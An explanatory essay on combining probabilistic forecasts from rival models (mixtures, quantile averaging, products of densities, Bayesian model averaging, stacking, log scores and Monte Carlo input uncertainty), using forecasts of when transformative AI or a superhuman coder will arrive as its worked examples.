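# Combining the forecasts of rival quantitative models: mixtures, Bayesian model averaging and stacking

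## What is combined, and the terms needed

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. Economists, statisticians and weather forecasters use it when they have more than one plausible model and cannot tell which is right. In its probabilistic form, each model supplies a probability distribution over the possible values, and the combined forecast is a weighted average of these distributions. Choosing the weights is harder than computing the average, and it is hardest when nobody has yet observed the quantity.

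The date on which advanced AI arrives is a quantity of this kind. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed five quantitative models of it. The earliest median, 2052, came from a model that estimates the computation needed to train such a system from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. The latest median, some time after the year 3000, came from a model that starts from a guess at the share of the necessary insights researchers have already had and extends the past pace of discovery in a straight line. The probabilities of arrival by 2100 ranged from 15 to 88 per cent. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing could have justified very different budgets depending on which model it used.

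Those numbers are now out of date, and newer forecasts give much nearer dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives several simple extrapolations that put a "superhuman AI researcher" between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The term means a system so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could then employ the best humans in the world. This milestone differs from the one in the 2023 review, so the two sets of dates are not exactly comparable, but the problem of merging forecasts is the same in both.

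The milestone in most of what follows is *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, as roughly AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The definition concerns effects on the world, and Karnofsky meant it to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". His colleague Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

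Averaging forecasts makes sense only if they all forecast the same thing. Epoch AI warned that its five models did not quite do this. One of them forecasts when it will be feasible to emulate a whole human brain on a computer, and another forecasts when the world economy will next shift to a much better mode of production. Either event might bring transformative AI with it, or come years before or after it.

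### Reading an arrival-date forecast

A serious forecast of an arrival date spreads probability over many dates. Three months before their November update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a distribution for an easier milestone, the "automated coder", in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's distribution had a 10 per cent chance of arrival by January 2027, 50 per cent by November 2027 and 90 per cent by April 2030. All three forecasts assumed that only technical limits would hold back progress.

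Each of these percentages is a *cumulative probability*, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. It can only rise or stay flat over time, and it levels off below 100 per cent if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. A *quantile* is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given percentage. Kokotajlo's 90 per cent quantile, for example, is April 2030. The *median* is the 50 per cent quantile, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

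The *density* is the steepness of the cumulative curve, or probability per unit of time. Kokotajlo's forecast puts 40 percentage points in the ten months from January to November 2027, a density of about four points a month. The next 40 points are spread over 29 months, a density of about 1.4 points a month. Adding up the density over any period gives the probability that the event happens in that period.

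Medians alone can hide most of a disagreement. Eli Lifland's median in the same update was January 2030, a little over two years after Kokotajlo's, but his 90 per cent quantile was October 2070, forty years after. Medians can also exaggerate a disagreement. The model in Epoch AI's review with a median beyond the year 3000 had a 10 per cent quantile of 2060. People in this field quote medians and other quantiles but rarely means, because a small chance of a date thousands of years away can change a mean greatly, and any chance of "never" leaves it without a finite value.

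### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that in a model, transformative AI arrives once somebody can afford the computation to train it. The rate at which the price of computation falls is a parameter of the model, and doubt about its value is *parameter uncertainty*. Doubt about the model's structure, such as whether affordable computation determines the date at all, is *model uncertainty*. Widening the range of prices does not account for the possibility that AI depends on an idea nobody has had. Analysts often ignore model uncertainty by picking one model and proceeding as if it had generated the data. Kaplan (2021), in *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, quotes a well-known 1999 warning that this habit leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions riskier than they look. The remedy in Steel (2019), *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, is to average over the parameter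 values inside each model and then over the models.

The inner average produces a *predictive distribution*. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that a model allows only two rates at which computation gets cheaper. At the fast rate it gives a 60 per cent chance of arrival by 2040, at the slow rate 10 per cent, and the data so far favour neither. The model's predictive probability of arrival by 2040 is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35 per cent. When a parameter can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral:

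p(ỹ | y, M) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ, M) p(θ | y, M) dθ

Here ỹ is the quantity not yet observed, y the observed data, M the model and θ its parameters. The last factor is the probability of each parameter value given the data. The result does not depend on θ, which is useful because rival models usually have quite different parameters and have only their predictions in common.

Each of these predictive distributions is a *component* of the combination, and their weighted average is a *mixture*. The *weights* are non-negative and sum to one.

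### Scoring a forecast

Comparing components, or mixtures of them, requires a measure of how good a probability was once the outcome is known. The usual choice is the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score for a yes-or-no event is zero, which means the forecast gave probability 1 to what happened.

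In Epoch AI's review, the biological model gave a 47 per cent probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2050, and the insight model gave 8 per cent. If it arrives by then, their logarithmic scores are ln 0.47 = −0.76 and ln 0.08 = −2.53, so the insight model scores almost 1.8 points lower. If it does not, the scores are ln 0.53 = −0.63 and ln 0.92 = −0.08, so the insight model scores about half a point higher. The penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so a forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happened would score minus infinity.

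Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, give two reasons for the log score's popularity. It is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is also *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Apart from rescaled versions of it, no other score has both properties.

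When the forecast is for a date, the log score is the logarithm of the density at the date on which the event occurred. Because the score is local, a forecast with a sharp peak in 2040 gets no credit for being close if the event comes in 2041. Other proper scores do reward near misses. One example, listed in Yao's *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the gap between the forecast's whole cumulative curve and a curve that jumps from zero to one on the actual date. Yao still recommends the log score in general. A density can exceed one, and its value depends on whether one counts in months or years, so only differences between log scores are meaningful for dates.

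Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, but forecasts of intermediate quantities can. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated from a report by the evaluation group METR that AI had already sped up AI progress at one leading company to 1.7 times its historical rate. The most aggressive of their model-based forecasts from August had put less than 4 per cent on a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast gets a log score below ln 0.04, or about −3.2. The estimate is uncertain, because METR's range for the total acceleration, from all causes, was 1.3 to 3 times.

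A single score is partly luck. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* takes the luck out by asking how much log score a forecast loses on average against the true probabilities. Return to the 2050 question and suppose that the true probability of arrival was 47 per cent. Averaged over both outcomes, a forecast of 47 per cent scores −0.69 and a forecast of 8 per cent scores −1.23. The difference, 0.54, is the divergence. With p for the true probability and q for the forecast, the formula is

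KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and for dates the sum over two outcomes becomes an integral over all of them. It is zero when the forecast matches the truth and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. Had the truth been 8 per cent and the forecast 47, the loss would have been only 0.37, because giving too little probability to something that happens fairly often costs more than giving too much to something rare.

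With real data, nobody knows the true distribution p, so nobody can compute a forecast's Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. But the term that depends only on p is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when comparing two forecasts. The forecast with the higher expected log score therefore has the smaller divergence, and an average over many past outcomes can estimate the expected score.

### Whether the true model is on the list

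All this depends on what it means to call a model "true". Statisticians usually examine that question with a classification from the 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, in which José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three relations between reality and a list of candidate models, denoted M.

A problem is *M-closed* when the true model is on the list but we don't know which one it is. For example, a colleague might pick one of three formulas, generate data from it on a computer, and hand over the data and all three formulas. Vehtari and Ojanen also use a computer simulation as their example. They say that such situations are rare, but think it is often reasonable enough to treat a problem as M-closed.

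A setting is *M-complete* when a true model exists but is not on the list. For example, an engineer may entirely trust a full simulation of the air flowing round a wing, yet compare three quick formulas because the simulation takes a week to run. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, mention ease of computation and ease of communication as reasons for keeping to the list.

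In an *M-open* problem, no true model can be written down. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, give the example of Shakespeare's collected works, taken as one long sequence of letters. The sequence certainly had a source. One can predict its next letter better than by guessing, and language models have since become much better at this, but even a good predictor of the letters does not describe how Shakespeare produced them.

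Authors draw the line between M-complete and M-open differently. Clarke and colleagues call a problem M-complete if one can plausibly suppose that a true model exists, even one too complicated for anyone to state. Yao and colleagues classify a problem as M-open if nobody can state the true model. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, follows Bernardo and Smith in basing the distinction on what the analyst believes. The problem is M-complete if the analyst has a separate model that he or she believes, and M-open if not, perhaps for lack of time or competence.

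AI arrival dates are M-open in the sense Yao and colleagues use. The models are deliberate simplifications, and nobody supposes that insights literally arrive along a straight line or that AI is due after a certain number of doublings of the economy. No forecaster has a true model to check the list against, because writing one down would mean specifying future discoveries, investment and laws. A reader who sides with Clarke and colleagues could still call the problem M-complete, perhaps rightly, on the grounds that some process will settle the date and so a true model exists in principle. Even the people who build the most detailed models do not treat them as the truth. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to, Lifland moved his forecast later than his model's output, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations in the model.

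The classification affects what a weight can mean. In Gutiérrez-Peña's summary, assigning probabilities to the models on the list makes no sense outside the M-closed case. Steel accepts such probabilities and interprets each as a belief that the model would be a useful proxy for the real process.

There are three main ways to set the weights. One is by judgment. In the August update, each author decided how much to trust three methods of forecasting the automated coder. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability, given the data, that it is the true one. Stacking uses the weights that make the mixture predict best on data held back from the fitting.

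## How a weighted mixture of distributions works

A mixture averages cumulative probabilities one date at a time. Suppose that model k has weight wₖ and that Fₖ(t) is the probability it gives to arrival by date t. The mixture's probability of arrival by t is then

F(t) = Σ wₖ Fₖ(t)

where the sum runs over all the models. Densities average in the same way. So does the chance that the event never happens: a component with weight 0.4 and a 20 per cent chance of "never" adds 8 percentage points of "never" to the mixture. Statisticians also call the result a *linear opinion pool*, and the review *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* calls the procedure probability averaging.

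*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives the mixture formula for rival statistical models from the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the probability of each hypothesis times the probability of the event under that hypothesis. In this derivation, each model is a hypothesis, and its weight is the probability that the model is correct.

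One can also build a mixture by repeatedly picking a model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and drawing one date from it. After many repetitions, the collected dates follow the mixture. This method is useful for simulation models that produce only samples.

### A worked example

In this example, model A's distribution for the arrival date is normal (bell-shaped) with mean 2032 and standard deviation 4 years, and model B's is normal with mean 2055 and standard deviation 12 years. A has a weight of 0.6 and B has a weight of 0.4. Normal curves simplify the arithmetic, but about a tenth of A's probability falls before 2027, and a real forecast would cut that part off.

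Out of 10,000 draws, about 6,000 come from A and 4,000 from B. By 2040 the cumulative probability is 97.7 per cent in A and 10.6 per cent in B, so in the mixture it is 0.6 × 0.977 + 0.4 × 0.106, or 63 per cent.

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the components' means:

μ = Σ wₖ μₖ = 0.6 × 2032 + 0.4 × 2055 = 2041.2

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, takes one more step. Dates from A scatter around 2032 with a variance of 4², or 16, but 2032 is itself 9.2 years from the overall mean. Their average squared distance from 2041.2 is therefore 16 + 9.2², or 100.6. For dates from B it is 144 + 13.8², or 334.4. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 194.2, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 13.9 years. In general,

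σ² = Σ wₖ σₖ² + Σ wₖ (μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the *within-model* variance, the average of the models' own variances. The second is the *between-model* variance, which comes from the distance between their means. Here they are 67.2 and 127.0, so about two thirds of the variance comes from the gap between the means of A and B, which makes the mixture wider than either component.

The mixture also has two humps. Its density is about 6 percentage points a year near 2032, falls below 1 point a year around 2043, and rises again to 1.3 points near 2055. The mean of 2041.2 lies close to the bottom of the dip, so it is a poor guess at the actual date.

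Drawing a date from each model and averaging the two dates is an easy mistake to make. If the draws are independent and the average uses the same weights, the mean is right but the standard deviation is only 5.4 years. The averaged dates have a 35 per cent probability of falling between 2040 and 2045, compared with 5 per cent under the mixture.

The mixture's median is about 2035.4, when A's cumulative probability is 80 per cent and B's is 5 per cent (0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50). People often make a similar mistake with medians by taking the weighted average of A's (2032) and B's (2055), which gives 2041.2. By that date A has reached 98.9 per cent and B 12.5 per cent, so the mixture is already at 64 per cent. The median has to lie in the later part of A's range because A supplies 60 per cent of the draws and nearly all of them fall before 2041, but different weights could move it a long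 way.

A forecaster who does want the average of the medians can get it by averaging quantiles, which gives the *Vincent average*. For each percentage, one averages the dates at which the models reach it. With A and B this produces another normal distribution, with mean and median 2041.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12, or 7.2 years. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods for epidemic models. For cases in which nobody can check the forecasts before a decision is due, it advises choosing by what one believes about the models' disagreement. Averaging quantiles treats each model as a noisy copy of one correct distribution, so that high and low forecasts should cancel out. A mixture treats the models as alternative possible futures and keeps the disagreement. For A and B the second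 view is more natural, since neither model supports a compromise date in the early 2040s.

A mixture keeps the disagreement between models, which can make its forecast too wide. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, over many cases, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Howerton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is itself calibrated only when the forecasts are identical. But the extra width can help when the individual models are overconfident.

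### When to mix, multiply or take the earliest date

A mixture is right when the models are competing hypotheses and at most one of them holds. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the clearest case, in which one model is roughly correct, the others add nothing useful, and nobody knows which one is correct. Using weights that sum to one also assumes that one of the listed models holds. An analyst who sees a 10 per cent chance that both A and B are badly wrong should scale their weights down to 0.54 and 0.36 and give the remaining 0.10 to a third, much vaguer distribution.

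The weights also have to be the same for every date. Someone might trust A more about the near future and B more about the distant future, and so use weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for arrival by 2040 but 0.4 and 0.6 for arrival later. The two probabilities would then be 63 and 55 per cent, which add up to 118 per cent. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, make this point about experts with different specialities. They also report a theorem for cases with more than two possible outcomes. If the combined probability of any event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event, and the rule for combining them preserves unanimous opinions, then the rule must be a weighted average with fixed weights.

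Dietrich and List nevertheless conclude that such averaging can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the truth. One of their tests is that new information should have the same effect whether it comes before or after the merging. Suppose it is 2040 and transformative AI has not arrived. Updating A and B separately and then mixing them leaves A with a weight of 0.6. Mixing first and then discarding every draw up to 2040 leaves a sample in which only about 4 per cent of the draws come from A. The results differ because the first procedure never updates the weights. If the weights are probabilities of hypotheses, A's failure should lower A's weight, and with that change the order no longer matters. The objection therefore has more force against averaging the opinions of a panel with fixed voting shares than against a mixture of rival models.

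Now suppose that A and B are two laboratories' measurements of the same quantity. Each result is the true value plus an error, so both can be sound at once, and together they pin the value down better than either alone. The usual procedure here is to multiply the densities and rescale the product so that its total probability is one:

f(t) = c · f_A(t) · f_B(t)

Hill (2008), in *Conflations of Probability Distributions*, explains the product as the distribution of the values that remain when one draws a value from each distribution independently and keeps only the pairs that agree. With A and B, about six pairs in a thousand agree to within half a year.

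The product of normal distributions is also normal. Its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the components' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means weighted by precision. A and B have precisions of 1/16 and 1/144, a ratio of nine to one, so the product's mean is 0.9 × 2032 + 0.1 × 2055, or 2034.3. Its variance is 1/(1/16 + 1/144), or 14.4, which makes the standard deviation 3.8 years. The product is narrower than either component, as it should be if both are good measurements. Hill shows that multiplying even two identical normal distributions halves the variance, whereas mixing them changes nothing.

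Suppose instead that A and B describe different routes to the same event, either of which would be enough. A might be a forecast for scaled-up neural networks and B one for the emulation of a human brain on a computer. Both routes may eventually work, and the event happens when the first one does. The procedure is to draw a date from each model and keep the earlier. If the two dates are independent, the event has not happened by t only if both routes have failed so far, so

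F(t) = 1 − (1 − F_A(t)) × (1 − F_B(t))

The result is almost the same as A, with a median of 2031.9. A second route can only make the date earlier, and B's dates are rarely early enough to do that. In the mixture, however, B makes the forecast later, because the mixture allows for the possibility that A is wrong. If the event needed both routes, its date would be the later one in each pair, and the median would be about 2055.

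| Operation on A and B | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 2041.2 | 2035.4 | 13.9 | 32% |
| Average of quantiles, same weights | 2041.2 | 2041.2 | 7.2 | 30% |
| Product of densities | 2034.3 | 2034.3 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Earlier of two independent dates | 2031.8 | 2031.9 | 4.1 | below 0.1% |

Some relations between models fit none of these operations. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a warning from Yao and colleagues that no weighted average can reproduce the true distribution when it arises in certain other ways, such as from adding quantities together. For example, if AI needed a conceptual breakthrough and then a long construction programme, its arrival date would depend on the sum of the two waiting times. A mixture of one model of each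 wait would put the date too early, whatever the weights.

### Roodman's objection to the biological anchors report

AI forecasters have disputed whether to mix or multiply distributions. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* presents the biological model that had the earliest median in Epoch AI's review. The model is itself a mixture, because Cotra weighted several biological anchors and averaged the resulting distributions. David Roodman objected to the averaging in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2021), written in April 2020.

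The objection was that the anchors contradict one another, although in principle they all measure the same thing. Averaging their distributions ignores the constraint that they must agree. A Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one quantity would multiply the distributions and rescale the result. Roodman acknowledged that this can have an odd consequence. When two distributions barely overlap, their product can be concentrated between them, where both have low probability, because values there are the least unlikely if both distributions are right.

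Roodman made the argument to get forecasters to ask how such different frameworks could be reconciled, and whether one better framework could replace them. He did not want Cotra to multiply the anchors mechanically. His own candidate for a better framework had two levels of training. The inner level was the training of a single neural network, which corresponds to what an animal learns in its lifetime. The outer level was the search for a good design, which corresponds to evolution in nature and to the work of AI researchers.

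Readers of the review replied that the anchors are hypotheses, not measurements. Cotra was estimating the chance that the first achievable transformative AI would resemble each anchor. Some anchors exclude each other. One describes a network that needs only brief stretches of experience to learn from each attempt, and another describes a network that needs long ones. The first transformative system cannot fit both descriptions, so it makes no sense to ask for the date on which the two agree. The readers accepted that multiplying would be correct if each anchor were a separate source of information about one fixed requirement.

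In the example, 80 per cent of B's probability falls after 2045. If A and B are rival hypotheses and B has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the combined forecast should put about 32 per cent of its probability after 2045, as the mixture does. The product of the two distributions puts only 0.2 per cent there, so anyone who relied on it would hardly prepare for a late arrival.

The product's standard deviation also doesn't depend on how far apart the models' means are. If B's mean moves from 2055 to 2155, the product's mean moves to 2044.3, but its standard deviation stays at 3.8 years. That date is three standard deviations above A's mean and nine below B's. It is sensible to conclude from such a gap that at least one model is wrong. Hill describes a milder case from physics, in which the task group behind the 2006 recommended values of the physical constants found two serious inconsistencies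 in its data and multiplied the uncertainties of the measurements involved by 1.5. Hill thought the inconsistency was only apparent, because normally distributed errors can produce a gap of any size. On that view, the original gap between A and B is tolerable, because two measurements with A's and B's standard deviations would differ by 23 years or more about 7 per cent of the time.

The replies are right about the arithmetic, provided that each anchor is a hypothesis. Each component of a mixture should be the forecast one would make if its hypothesis were true. One reader, defending Cotra, pointed out that the evolution anchor does not allow for human engineers being more efficient than natural selection, and that Cotra treated it as a soft upper bound. Weighting an upper bound as if it were a forecast of the requirement moves probability towards dates that are too late. Roodman's request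 for a single coherent account is a reasonable response to such components, even though multiplying them would be worse than averaging them.

### Dependence between the models

A mixture does not assume that the models are independent, because each draw uses only one of them. But near-duplicate models get too much weight if each is counted separately. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weights to A and B, then adds a lightly edited copy of A as a third equal member. The probability of arrival by 2040 rises from 54 to 69 per cent without any new evidence. Near-duplicates should therefore share a single model's weight. If A and B both rely on the same mistaken figure for the price of computation, the mixture contains the mistake whatever the weights.

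Multiplying distributions requires much more than mixing them. The sources' errors must be independent, and any starting assumption they share must count only once. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the second requirement with two experts who have independent evidence and both arrive at a probability of 25 per cent. If both started from 50 per cent, each found evidence against the event, and the combined probability should be 10 per cent. If both started from 10 per cent, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability should be 50 per cent. A mixture gives 25 per cent in both cases. Dietrich and List's version of multiplication divides out the shared starting point, but they note that even this fails when the experts' private information is correlated.

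A modest correlation between the errors of A and B can eliminate the apparent gain from multiplying them. If we again treat A and B as measurements with normal errors, and the correlation between those errors is one third, the best combination is A alone, with a standard deviation of 4. A correlation of that size would not be surprising, because models of AI progress share much of their data on chips, spending and algorithms.

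People's forecasts usually rest on evidence that overlaps but isn't identical. Where everyone has the same information, Dietrich and List favour *geometric pooling*, which multiplies the densities after raising each to the power of its weight. With weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, this gives a mean of 2033.6 and a standard deviation of 5.0, much closer to the product than to the mixture. For a yes-or-no question, the method amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that this did better than averaging probabilities on Metaculus, a site where many people forecast the same questions. That is good evidence about pooling people's overall judgments, but it has less bearing on models such as A and B, because each leaves out whatever would make the other right.

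The distribution of the earliest date depends on how the routes' dates are correlated. A chip shortage, for example, might delay every route at once. Correlation hardly matters for A and B, because B so rarely comes first, but it matters more when the routes are evenly matched. If two routes are independent and each has A's distribution, the median date for the earlier one is 2029.8. If their dates always coincide, the median stays at 2032.

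## Uncertainty inside one model and uncertainty between models

Mixing forecasts does not change the width of each component. The modeller has to work out that width from the uncertainty in the model's inputs, usually by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs the model thousands of times with different inputs. If the modeller leaves out some of that uncertainty, the component is too narrow, and no choice of weights can widen it.

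### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

*Effective compute* is the computation used to train an AI, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose that in a simple model, effective compute grows at a constant rate, and transformative AI arrives once it has grown by a required amount. If it must grow a millionfold, or six *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), and it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the wait is 6 / 0.5, or 12 years. Counting from the start of 2027, transformative AI arrives in 2039.

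Monte Carlo simulation turns this single date into a distribution:

1. Put a distribution on each input. Here the requirement has a median of six orders of magnitude and an 80 per cent chance of lying between 3 and 12. The growth rate has a median of 0.5 and an 80 per cent chance of lying between 0.25 and 1. Both distributions are *lognormal*, which means that the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve.
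2. Draw one value for each input. Draw them jointly, so that values which tend to occur together in reality also occur together in the draws.
3. Run the model on these values and record the date.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The collected dates are the model's predictive distribution.

A modeller who samples the requirement but freezes the growth rate at 0.5 gets a much narrower result.

| Treatment of the inputs | Median | 80 per cent interval |
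|---|---|---|
| Growth rate frozen at 0.5 | 2039 | 2033 to 2051 |
| Independent draws of both inputs | 2039 | 2031 to 2059 |
| Joint draws, correlation of −0.7 between the logarithms | 2039 | 2030 to 2070 |

The median is the same in all three rows, so a reader who looks only at the median can't tell that anything is missing. The negative correlation in the last row might arise because an obstacle that makes AI harder to build also slows the search for better algorithms, so large requirements tend to come with slow growth. Independent draws would too often pair a large requirement with fast growth, and the two would partly cancel out, making the result too narrow. If the correlation were positive, independent draws would make the result too wide.

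*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses joint draws. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. One of its two models adds up the months AI needs to close a series of gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing real engineering work, such as handling large bodies of code. Each simulation run draws a set of normal values with a correlation of 0.7, converts each value to a percentile, and looks up the time needed to close the corresponding gap at that percentile. If one gap takes a long time to close in a run, the others therefore tend to as well.

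Positive correlation can make a sum much more uncertain. If six gaps each have a standard deviation of one year, their total has a standard deviation of 2.4 years when they are drawn independently and 5.2 years when every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

### Errors that every component shares

Suppose a forecaster mixes two models of this kind. One has a median requirement of 4 orders of magnitude and the other of 10, each with an 80 per cent interval from half to twice the median. Both hold growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Their median dates are 2035 and 2047, and the median of an equally weighted mixture falls in the second half of 2039.

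If growth is really one order of magnitude a year, every wait should be half as long. The two medians should be 2031 and 2037, and the equal mixture's should be early 2033. Changing the weights cannot correct this, since the median is still 2035 even with all the weight on the earlier model. A mistake in an input or assumption that all the components use is a *shared error*. The spread between the models does not reveal this error, because both use the same growth rate. The 12 years between their medians come from their different assumptions about the requirement.

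Each component model has to include the uncertainty about growth. If both models sample growth from the earlier distribution, the mixture's probability of arrival by the start of 2030 rises from 2 to 5 per cent, compared with 16 per cent at the correct growth rate. Sampling recovers only part of the difference because the true rate lies at the edge of the 80 per cent interval.

Cotra's biological anchors model had a similar problem. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised it for using single values for two central quantities, the time it takes the price of computation to halve and the efficiency of algorithms. He thought both should have been distributions that change over time, and that the model was probably overconfident without them. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes the criticism and compares the model's assumptions with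 later data. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, which made the model's forecast dates too late under every anchor.

Most of that error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 per cent a year but which turned out to be about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. A second source suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then assumed somewhat slower progress than these sources suggested, and said that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component.

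Replacing the single value with a distribution would not have been enough. Even a halving time of 13 months, the fastest in either source, means a gain of only about 90 per cent a year, so a distribution fitted to that evidence could easily have given very little probability to what happened. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis on such distributions might still have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term, which would have given Cotra a reason to spend more time on it.

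### One parameter or three models

Modellers partly choose where to draw the line between parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. Cotra, for example, treated short, medium and long *training horizons*, ranging from seconds to years, as separate anchors with separate weights. The training horizon is roughly the length of experience a network needs to learn from each attempt. A modeller could equally well make it a single continuous parameter and draw a new value in every run.

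Suppose the three horizons are one second, one hour and one year, with equal weights. On a logarithmic scale, their mean corresponds to about 80 minutes and their standard deviation is 3.1 orders of magnitude. A lognormal distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation on that scale. If the computation needed is proportional to the horizon, the two versions imply the same average requirement and the same overall spread. Under the variance formula for a mixture, that spread is between models in the three-model version and within a single model in the one-parameter version. The share of a forecast's variance that comes from disagreement between models therefore depends on what the modeller decided to call a model.

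The two versions still give distributions with different shapes. With growth at half an order of magnitude a year, the three horizons produce clusters of dates seven or eight years apart, and a horizon of one week gets no probability. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself. That range falls into one of the gaps, but the continuous version covers it. In Cotra's case, the gaps had little effect on the central date because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out.

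### Fitting a larger model

When one continuous parameter can connect the rival models, it may be better to fit a larger model than to average them. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, the statistician Andrew Gelman answered a reader who asked why anyone would average two small models when a larger one could contain both. Gelman thought it best, even for incompatible models, to build a "supermodel that continuously expands the original options".

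Two regressions might each predict an outcome from a different variable. A larger model can include both variables, with priors that pull weak effects towards zero, which is called *shrinkage*. Averaging the two small models shrinks effects more crudely, because it gives each effect some probability of being exactly zero. The larger model allows an effect to be small without being zero, and estimates its size from the data.

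Gelman also distrusts the weights that Bayesian averaging produces. In *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, he considers a parameter with a normal prior centred on zero and a very large standard deviation A. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the conclusions drawn within the model, but it divides the model's marginal likelihood by about ten. The model's weight therefore depends heavily on A, even though the data provide little information about what A should be.

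Gelman qualifies the advice and admits to not usually following it. Averaging can do better than the larger model if the analyst has to use priors that carry almost no information, because the data may then be insufficient to estimate all of the larger model's parameters. The larger model also has to make sense as a whole.

This last condition rules out expansion for some arrival-date models. A parameter can vary the training horizon continuously from an hour to a year, but no parameter can continuously turn a count of research insights into a count of computations. A modeller could describe a process that needs both, but that would be a new hypothesis with new inputs to guess. And when there are few data, the prior on the connecting parameter affects the forecast much as the weights did, so the modeller still has to use judgment, but in choosing the prior instead of the weights.

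### The growth curve in the AI 2027 forecast

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models includes a structural choice of this kind among its parameters. It forecasts when the *superhuman coder* will arrive, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extrapolates METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In April 2025 the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 15 minutes and was doubling about every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 10 working years, with an 80 per cent interval from one month to 1,200 years.

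Nobody knew whether that doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, in which it stays constant, and 45 per cent to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. He gave 10 per cent to *subexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50, 40 and 10 per cent respectively.

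In effect, every run picks one of the three curves at random and then draws the other inputs. This is how to simulate a mixture, so these probabilities are mixture weights, even though they appear in a table of parameters and the published graph shows a single distribution. The table below gives the waits each curve implies if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ignoring any speedup from AI contributing to its own development.

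| Growth curve | Lifland's weight | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to a 1-month or 1,200-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 37 | 28 or 41 |
| Exponential | 45% | 73 | 42 or 104 |
| Subexponential | 10% | 168 | 64 or 365 |

In the full model, AI's contribution to research shortens the wait for a superhuman coder under both growth curves and narrows the gap between them. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with the remaining inputs at their medians, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. Lifland's original median of August 2027 falls between these dates, and moving weight from one curve to the other would have shifted it.

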